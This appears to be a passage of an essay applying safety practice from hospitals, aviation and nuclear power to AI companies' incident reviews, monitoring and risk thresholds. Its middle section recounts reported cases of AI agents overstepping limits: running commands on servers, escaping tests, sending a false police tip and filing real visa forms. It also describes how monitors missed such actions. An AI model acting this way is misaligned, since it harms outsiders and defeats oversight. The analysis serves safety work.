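Small differences in an action can change its rank. The foundation rates having a second nurse look over a dose calculation as a weaker action, but having two nurses calculate the dose independently as an intermediate one, presumably because people who read a colleague's answer tend to see what they expect. Bringing back the colleague who checked launches would therefore be a fairly weak fix, though probably better than the paragraph in the guide.

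Suppose engineers launch 1,000 tests a year and choose the wrong setting in 1% of them. Training that halves the error rate still allows five wrong launches a year, and the number will rise again as trained people leave. A network block doesn't prevent any of the ten wrong launches, but it stops the agents in those tests from buying anything.

Companies still need some weak actions, such as training, because new engineers have to learn the rules. Like the foundation, the Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* advise American hospitals that training and policies are often necessary but rarely enough alone. The foundation wants every review to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action, and accepts weaker ones as a stopgap while the hospital prepares something better.

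The ranking is only a rule of thumb. It places visible involvement by leaders among the stronger actions, although leaders can forget as easily as nurses can. A strong action can also create new problems. If the network block stops a legitimate test of payment software, engineers will look for a workaround, which becomes a new latent condition if everyone uses it.

### Owners, deadlines and checks of effect

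Like Google, the National Patient Safety Foundation wants each action to have one named owner. It advises against assigning actions to a committee, because people who share responsibility for an action are less likely to carry it out. It also asks for a completion date and at least one measurement. The owner needs the authority and resources to make the change, which the reviewer at the invented company lacked.

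The foundation wants the chief executive, or another top manager, to approve or reject every proposed action. A manager who rejects one should write down the reason and tell the review team, so that the team can propose something else. Reviewers should not leave out an expensive repair because they expect a refusal. Top leaders are responsible for deciding whether a risk is worth keeping, and they need to see the alternative to make that decision.

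A process measure shows whether people carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. In the foundation's example, a hospital introduces technology to get staff to clean their hands more often. The process measure is hand-cleaning compliance, with a target of 95% across 100 staff-patient meetings observed over a week. The outcome measure is a 20% fall in infections that staff pass to patients, which takes longer to establish. The invented company could count how many test machines have the block, and then how many test agents still reach a real checkout.

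Suppose wrong launches happen three times a month on average and one in three leads to real orders. If the repair has no effect, there is about a 37% chance of a month without real orders (e^−1), but only a 5% chance of a month without a wrong launch (e^−3). So a company that counts near misses can discover much sooner that a repair has failed.

*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, an American society of health-care risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the last review meeting and audits to confirm that staff keep to the change for 12 to 18 months. An AI company may release several models in that time. A network block would protect against all of them, but if the repair was a change to one model's training, the company would have to recheck it with each release.

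### What studies of reviews have found

Hospitals often choose weak actions even when this guidance is available. In a 2018 study, Peter Hibbert and colleagues examined all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious incidents in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert panel rated 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. The panel found no strong recommendations in 72% of the analyses.

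Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reported something similar in 2017 after studying 302 reviews from eight years at an American academic medical centre. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, followed by process changes and reminders of existing policy. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated reviews.

Neither study shows that weak actions caused the repeats. Neither compared these hospitals with similar ones that had chosen stronger actions, and a large hospital will see some kinds of event again even if a good repair makes them rarer. The studies do show that trained reviewers with a standard method still tend to recommend what is cheap and within their power. There is no obvious reason reviewers at AI companies would be different. Strong repairs may be easier for them, though, because an AI company can sometimes change a permission on every machine in an afternoon,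 while a hospital has to buy new pumps.

Research on debriefs is more encouraging. In a debrief, people talk soon after a task about what went well and what went badly. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) conducted a meta-analysis that combined 46 samples from earlier studies, with 2,136 participants. People who had debriefs later performed 0.67 standard deviations better than comparison groups, which means the average debriefed person or team did better than about 75% of the comparison group. The benefit was similar for individuals and teams, and in simulated and real settings.

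This is good evidence that talking about a task helps the same people do similar tasks better. An AI company could reasonably expect its incident responders to improve if they discussed each drill afterwards. But the result provides very little evidence about rare accidents, and none about whether another team will install a network block six months later.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) used records of orbital launch attempts from 1957 to 2004 to study how an organisation's earlier successes and failures related to the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Those lessons still faded, though, and NASA's loss of Columbia after Challenger is a reminder of how much an organisation can forget.

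The study cannot isolate the effect of reviews, because a failed launch also tends to bring delays, redesigns and pressure from customers. Learning from failure is also probably easier with rockets than with AI systems, because everybody knows within minutes when a rocket has failed to reach orbit, and its builders may fly much the same design for years. An AI agent can do something wrong that its developer does not notice for months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

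### Anthropic's October 2026 report

This happened to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in a web tool.

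In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia that had a police form for tips. It wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

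In another case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the department processed none of them. A check on what the agents were submitting could have revealed the problem in May and prevented the August applications.

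The two cases look alike but seem to have different causes. Anthropic thinks the model that sent the tip was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The visa case fits what the company calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. A missing line in the instructions could explain the false tip, but the visa agent had been told where to work and went elsewhere.

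According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police were angry mostly about the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident," which they called unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so promising to tell outsiders faster would have addressed only about a tenth of the delay.

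Anthropic was already searching for incidents during this period. On 9 September, it reported that it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It reported finding no other cases as severe as its models' earlier break-ins. The company considers the false tip much less severe, so even a thorough search for break-ins could have missed it.

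Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". The police had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that would have vetted it, but that safeguard was the police's, not Anthropic's. The National Patient Safety Foundation advises hospitals to rate a near miss by its reasonable worst case. A similar rule would make the tip look more serious, because detectives could have spent days on it or raised a family's hopes for nothing.

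### Sorting the possible responses

Police said Anthropic had shut down the automated process that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The hospital ranking has no separate category for monitoring. A monitor that only alerts someone resembles an alarm, which is a weaker action, while one that blocks the agent is closer to the software changes in the intermediate group.

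| Response | Strength | Likely effect on the false tip | Likely effect on the visa applications | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction never to submit forms | Weaker | Would probably have prevented it | Doubtful, since the agent had already left the practice site | Cheap to write, but rules out useful tests |
| A monitor that alerts a person | Weaker | Too late to stop it, but could have cut 72 days to hours | Could have stopped the later ones | Staff time and false alarms |
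| A monitor that blocks the action first | Intermediate | Would have stopped it if the monitor recognised the problem | The same | Computing power, and tests spoiled by mistaken blocks |
| No live internet access | Stronger | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented them; the task would just have failed | Less realistic tests, and copies of websites to build and maintain |

To see how the responses combine, suppose a company runs 100,000 tests and the agent tries to send something harmful in one of every thousand, or 100 times in total. If a clear instruction prevents 90% of these attempts, ten remain. If a blocking monitor catches 95% of those, the company can expect about one harmful submission for every 200,000 tests. Cutting off the agent's internet access prevents all 100, if the isolation works.

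An agent that took "never submit a form" literally could hardly research anything, because the search box on a website is often technically a form. An instruction to submit only harmless forms would leave the model to decide which are harmless, and a model that thought its tip was example content might decide wrongly.

A monitor can miss behaviour it wasn't designed to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after the earlier break-ins, the company introduced a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It looks for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It might well have missed the false tip, because that test was supposed to use the internet and filling in a form is not an escape.

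When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on three of the break-ins, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A company that relies on monitors should therefore use some that judge actions without considering the model's explanation.

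Even the strongest response depends on someone setting it up correctly. In the break-ins, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Every test could first try to reach an outside address and stop automatically if it connects. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure, which should at least leave fewer places where someone can make this mistake.

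Isolation also makes testing less realistic. Customers' agents use the live web, with its broken pages and strange forms. If a company tests only on tidy copies, some failures will first appear when a customer is using the product. This is a good reason for Anthropic to make the suspension temporary, but doing so also means the company plans to replace its strongest measure with an intermediate one.

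The decision to reconnect, such as OpenAI's restart of its tests in July, therefore matters as much as the suspension did. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but it built the tools knowing about those cases, as OpenAI did with its improved monitors. If there were 20 cases and the tools blocked them all, they could still miss up to about 14% of future cases, even if those were like these 20. Tools with that miss rate would block all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told reporters that the disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

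A company could write down the monitor's required catch rate before testing starts, and ask people who did not build the monitor to supply cases its builders have never seen. Anthropic has used similar conditions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. Voluntary US federal guidance from October also calls for developers to strengthen controls before systems resume operation, according to Hoefer.

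### Making an incident into a permanent test

After fixing a bug, software engineers often write a regression test, a small program that recreates the bug, and run it on every later version. An AI company can do something similar. For the visa case, it could build an isolated copy of the situation, in which the practice form fails to load and the model can reach a convincing "live" form, and record how often the model submits the live one. The test would preserve the lesson after everyone who remembers the incident has left.

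One run without a failure would prove little. A company that wants to be fairly sure a model fails less than 1% of the time needs about 300 such runs in a row (0.99^300 is roughly 5%). It also has to decide in advance what failure rate would stop a release.

Anthropic built tests of this kind from its own break-ins and from incidents at other companies. In a simulated version of the most serious case, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, was about 30%. This is an improvement, but 30% is still high for an action that could damage someone else's systems.

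The figures are also hard to interpret, as Anthropic acknowledges. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might be more careful on the real internet. But a model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so a low failure rate would not be fully reassuring either.

A test made from one incident can also be too narrow. Anthropic admits that its release testing, which now covers the break-ins, "did not anticipate them". It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has now run one, but a model could pass that exercise and still file a real visa application when a practice form fails to load. Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins on 30 July, and agents were submitting visa forms again in August.

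The company has to decide how broadly to define the failure. A test with a police tip form would catch almost nothing else. A test of whether a model sends any public body a form it should not would also cover the visa applications. An even broader test, of whether a model affects outsiders who have not agreed to take part, would include the break-ins and the thirty-one orders from the web shop. Broader tests catch more, but reviewers have to settle many borderline cases, such as whether an automated visit to a small website counts.

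Training can make a narrow test misleading. If developers train a model on the scenarios they use for testing, it may learn those scenarios without becoming more careful elsewhere. They can check for this by writing, say, 40 variants, training on 20 and holding back the rest. If the failure rate falls from 30% to 2% on the first set but only to 25% on the second, the model has mostly learned the test. Anthropic used a held-back test for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. More alignment training reduced the bias on that test, although the company never found a definitive cause. Anthropic has also reported that new scenarios still reveal misbehaviour after progress on its older tests for blackmail.

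Permanent tests also accumulate. With 200 tests at 300 runs each, every new model needs 60,000 runs before release, and somebody under time pressure will eventually suggest dropping the tests that every recent model has passed. Sometimes that will be right, because a newer test covers the same failure. But a long record of passes may also mean that models now recognise the test. Each test therefore needs an owner, like any other corrective action, and anyone who wants to drop one should have to explain in writing what will catch the failure if it returns.

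## Finding hazards before they cause an incident

A permanent test catches only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. The conditions behind the web-shop incident existed before the agent placed its first order, but nobody at the invented company had the job of looking for them. Aviation regulators require each airline to give people that job and to name one executive who answers for the result.

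### Safety management systems in aviation

A safety management system is a formal set of duties and routines for finding hazards, controlling them and checking the controls. The FAA gave American airlines until March 2018 to set one up. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators, air-tour companies and certain aircraft manufacturers.

The system starts with a safety policy, which must name an accountable executive. This person has the final say over the airline's operations, controls the money and staff needed to run them, and is ultimately responsible for safety even when others do the daily work. An airline therefore can't give the role to a safety manager who would have to ask someone else to pay for a repair.

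The other three parts are routines. In safety risk management, the airline looks for hazards whenever it plans or changes a system or procedure. It estimates how bad and how likely the harm would be, and adds controls if it finds the risk unacceptable. In safety assurance, it uses audits, operating data, investigations and confidential staff reports to check whether the controls work. Safety promotion means training people and telling them what the airline has learned.

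The rule about changes would probably have helped the invented company most. It would have required the team that made the real web the default in the spring to ask who else used that setting, and the manager who moved the launch checker to say who would check launches instead.

These systems are widely required, but evidence that they prevent accidents is limited. In 2012 Matthew Thomas reviewed the research for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau and found few good studies. Those studies associated well-implemented systems with better safety, but they could not establish which parts mattered most. American passenger airlines had no accident that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, but nine of those years came before the FAA's deadline. Some airlines had adopted the system voluntarily by then, so this record doesn't show whether the systems prevent accidents.

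A company can also have a formal safety management system that has little effect on the people who do the work. The procedures in Boeing's system followed the official frameworks, but an expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that employees found them confusing. The panel also found that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently.

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by an American scientific committee, describes this problem as one of several stages that organisations can move through. At the "reactive" stage, managers think individuals cause failures, and they change procedures after incidents without following up. At the "bureaucratic" stage, a safety officer collects more and more statistics, which may not measure the actual risk. People regularly discuss near misses and act on emerging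 hazards only at the "proactive" stage. The committee warns that the stages predict nothing by themselves and that organisations can return to earlier ones.

The committee did not expect companies with new kinds of aviation technology to start at the proactive stage. The habits that help a young company develop products may even make it harder for the company to show that those products are safe. But the National Academies suggested the FAA could require a well-designed safety management system before letting such a company test its ideas, and allow it to expand as it demonstrates safe performance. AI companies are probably closer to these newcomers than to established airlines, so this seems a fairer standard for them.

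### Three ways to look for hazards

In failure mode analysis, which the American military developed in the 1940s, engineers go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would happen next and how they would notice. Many then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. For an agent with internet access, a network filter failing to block a real payment page might score 7, 4 and 8, which makes 224. A browser crash might score 2, 9 and 1, which makes 18, so the engineers would address the filter first.

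Multiplying the scores can hide serious problems. A leak of the company's passwords might score 10, 2 and 2, which multiply to 40, and rank below a nuisance that scores 3, 5 and 4, which multiply to 60. Sensible analysts therefore look at every severe failure, whatever its combined score. The method also examines one part at a time, so it could miss an incident like the web-shop one, which happened without any part being broken.

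Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with such accidents in mind. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the situations that could lead to them, such as an agent acting on a real business that has not agreed to a test. Then they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In the web-shop case, managers set rules for engineers, engineers start and stop the agent, the agent operates a browser, and a dashboard shows the engineers what the agent is doing. For each command in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

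| What could go wrong with a command | Example: the engineer's command to stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The engineer sees "order completed" and thinks the test is going well |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The agent stops after paying but before it can cancel a wrong order |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert arrives after the last purchase |
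| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent restarts before anyone understands what it did |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. For example, an engineer might not stop a harmful run because the dashboard looks the same for real and dummy orders. The analysts could discover this from the diagram before anyone ran the test. The last row would have been a useful warning for OpenAI in July 2026, when it resumed its hacking tests two days after taking a compromised service offline.

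STPA takes time and skill, and it gives no probabilities, so a company needs another way to decide which hazard to fix first. It also may not find much more than the older method, failure mode analysis. When Sardar Sulaman and colleagues tried both on a car's collision-avoidance system in 2019, almost every type of hazard turned up in both analyses, though failure mode analysis found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. Since an AI agent is mostly software, this is a modest reason to prefer STPA for it.

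The premortem is much quicker. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader asks the team to imagine that it has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them aloud. In a premortem held before an agent was given internet access, someone at the invented company might write, "The dummy shop was down, so people borrowed each other's files." One of the engineers who had noticed the wrong setting might also mention it, because predicting a mistake is less embarrassing than confessing to one.

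In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to judge a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. This suggests that the exercise reduces overconfidence, though people can lose confidence without finding the right hazards. It also can't reveal a danger that nobody in the room can imagine. Still, it takes only an hour and seems well worth doing. Its results and data from past incidents can both be used in either of the longer analyses.

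### Risk tolerance and the numbers leaders need

These methods can produce long lists of hazards, and no company will fix every one. Leaders have to set the company's risk tolerance, which is how much risk they will accept, preferably before they know which project their decision will delay.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) explains how to turn a risk tolerance into measurements staff can use every day. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful actions a monitor catches. Leaders set a threshold for each. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the company pauses development until the controls are good enough.

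The two thresholds depend on each other, because a more dangerous model needs better safeguards to stay within the same tolerance. Campos and colleagues point out that frontier developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks and so, in practice, must limit risk mainly by limiting what the model can do. They suggest connecting test scores to real harm through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts could choose tasks that a model can complete only if it is also capable of causing harm beyond the company's tolerance.

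In an invented example, a company runs an agent 200 times a week, or 10,400 times a year. The agent takes an out-of-bounds action once every 2,000 runs on average, or 5.2 times a year. The monitor misses 10% of these actions, so the company should expect about 0.52 undetected actions a year. Its leaders have set their tolerance at one a year, so this is acceptable. Then a product team gets permission for ten times as many runs. The agent and the monitor don't change, but the company should now expect 5.2 undetected actions a year, which is above the tolerance.

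| Indicator | At 200 runs a week | At 2,000 runs a week | When leaders could see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 200 a week | 2,000 a week | When the team asks for computing power |
| Out-of-bounds actions per run | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Never, because it stays the same |
| Share that the monitor misses | 10% | 10% | Never, because it stays the same |
| Actions that the monitor catches | About 4.7 a year | About 47 a year | In the weeks after the increase |
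| Actions that nobody sees | About 0.52 a year | About 5.2 a year | Perhaps only when an outsider complains |

Leaders should have received the planned number of runs first, because it changes before the agent does anything. It is easy to overlook because it looks like a measure of business growth. Leaders who followed only the agent's error rate and the monitor's miss rate would have seen no change in either. The number of caught actions rises, but too late to inform the decision, and an optimistic manager could take 47 catches as proof that the monitor is working well.

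The company would exceed its tolerance at about 385 runs a week, so it could require a decision from its leaders before anyone goes above that number. They might allow 2,000 runs a week if the monitor misses no more than 1.9% of out-of-bounds actions, which would return the expected number of unseen actions to one a year. To be fairly sure the monitor is this good, staff would need to stage about 155 such actions and see it catch them all. A monitor that misses 1.9% would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.981^155).

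Even this calculation could be too optimistic. It assumes that the agents fail independently, but OpenAI's agents used a message board to share information in the summer of 2026. If one agent finds a way past the monitor and tells the others, the monitor's average performance last year is a poor guide to its performance over the next month.

### The thresholds that frontier developers use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply part of this approach to whole models. They use capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would mean a model needs stronger safeguards.

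Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four kinds of hazard. The first is AI that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the second is AI that could help well-resourced teams develop new ones. The third is AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth is systems that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

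For each threshold, Anthropic separately describes what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promised more before it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

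Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This could well be true of a pause by a single company. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Airlines have less of this problem because a regulator holds them all to the same rules. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

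Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that case, and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Recognizing either situation requires knowing a good deal about competitors, who have reasons to keep such information secret.

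Anthropic has already reached the research threshold, which is crossed when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal pace, probably because of automation. At that pace, one year brings two years' worth of progress. If models normally become nine times as good in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would instead become 81 times as good (9 × 9).

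*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported this risk to investors over two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

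Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can hardly check forecasts they can't see, and Zinner notes that some are missing from the public record. METR could at least check the figures in Anthropic's August report, because it had access to the unredacted version. It calculated from them that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in mid-July.

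Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Under its plan, Anthropic will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It will also carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings with outside review. These measures are substantial, but Campos and colleagues would also require a minimum standard for each, and a pause in development until the company met it.

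OpenAI came closer to such a hold in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical level.

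One way a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had to work out a response quickly, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, much of that work was still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the activities it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

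This was a good use of a threshold, because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of danger. Before the Challenger launch, NASA put the burden of proof on the people urging caution. But the thresholds gave OpenAI much less help with the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. They are based on what a model can do, while much of the danger in July came from the way OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left some training and testing that involved tools unmonitored.

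An aviation-style risk assessment would have covered each new test as well as each new model. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. In August it said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025, sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025. This is a sensible leading indicator as long as the gap between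 the two levels is wide enough, because the warning would come too late if a new model passed both at once.

### How far this meets the standard of other industries

Aircraft designers have to show that a failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. None of the three AI frameworks sets a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe how to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" without specifying how low that is, so each developer could judge its own risk by a different standard.

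Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the same problem in its main claims. It rates severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed. One reader might take these words to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe (0.05 × 0.40). Another might take them to mean 0.5% and 80%, which leaves a 0.1% risk (0.005 × 0.20). Both readers could accept the report's wording even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of twenty.

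Other companies have provided even less to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 16% for turning its risk tolerance into measurable criteria, because it named tests but not the results that would make the company act. The framework scored 0% for explaining why its tolerance differed from those of other industries. This assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite and the incidents of 2026, so some scores may be out of date.

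Several hazardous industries also expect a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called in September for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of the relevant kind continues. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. This is fair, since even aviation could not have met its present standard when aircraft were new. But the risk of unpredicted behaviour is also a reason to increase capability in smaller steps.

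### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows how likely a new kind of AI system is to fail in a new way, and that a numerical estimate only makes a guess look scientific. Leaders under pressure may then choose the guess that lets them continue. Anthropic's experience gives this criticism some support. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that ruling out its research threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It has since changed the threshold's definition twice, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

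Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' figure was worse than having no figure, because it reassured people. The engineers' figure was partly a guess too, but it would have been a very good basis for decisions. The lesson may be to ask people close to the work for estimates, and to investigate large disagreements.

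Leaders who approve 2,000 runs a week are guessing that the risk is acceptable, even if they don't write down a number. A colleague who knows better will find it easier to challenge a written estimate than a general feeling of confidence.

The guess often doesn't have to be accurate either. In the invented example, suppose the agent's true rate of out-of-bounds actions could be anywhere from one in 500 runs to one in 10,000. At 2,000 runs a week, the company should expect between about 1 and 21 unseen actions a year. Even the best case is slightly over its tolerance, so it needs a better monitor whichever rate is right. At 200 runs a week, the range is 0.1 to 2.1, which falls on both sides of the tolerance, so a better estimate would be worth getting.

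Companies can also measure minor events that happen often enough to count. An agent that probes a system it should leave alone usually does no harm, but a rising rate of such probing is a warning. The counts will give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A company that records five events in a year could have a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 12 a year, but it still learns much more from that count than from having had no disasters.

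These replies are weakest for the dangers that worry people most. A model that hides its intentions may produce no minor events to count, and data on past models can't rule out a new ability in the next one. In these cases, it seems better to use precautions that don't depend on estimating a probability, such as isolating the model or requiring a hold when nobody can rule out a dangerous capability. Such holds would delay some harmless models, and someone would need the authority to impose them.

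A company can at least check how accurate its risk estimates are. Before each release, its experts could write down how likely they think various problems are and, a year later, compare those forecasts with what happened. If problems they had rated at 1% occur in one release out of ten, leaders will have reason to doubt later 1% estimates.

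## What leaders in other hazardous industries did

Someone with the authority to stop dangerous work also needs a reason to use it when stopping is expensive. After an accident in 1979, the heads of America's nuclear utilities set up a system that gave each of them such a reason. BP's leaders had plenty of safety figures but paid attention to the wrong ones. The chief executive of an aluminium company became famous for closely following a single safety figure.

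### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The industry cancelled 100 planned plants and received no new licence for 32 years, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former utility executive. A presidential commission told the utilities to set and police their own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board is made up mainly of industry chief executives.

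INPO's main work is inspecting plants. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the inspections as they were in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Every two years, a team of about 20 people studied a site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They watched operators respond to simulated problems, examined maintenance and training, and looked at how the plant had dealt with earlier problems. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

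INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites received a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at the conference dinner. A former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

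These meetings made it hard for a chief executive to remain unaware of a bad plant. The others present knew the business well enough to recognise a poor excuse, and they sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant. But the public never saw the grades. INPO shared useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the site, and told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems. Secrecy probably makes people more candid, but INPO's work is harder to check as a result. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether some inspections were rigorous enough and whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

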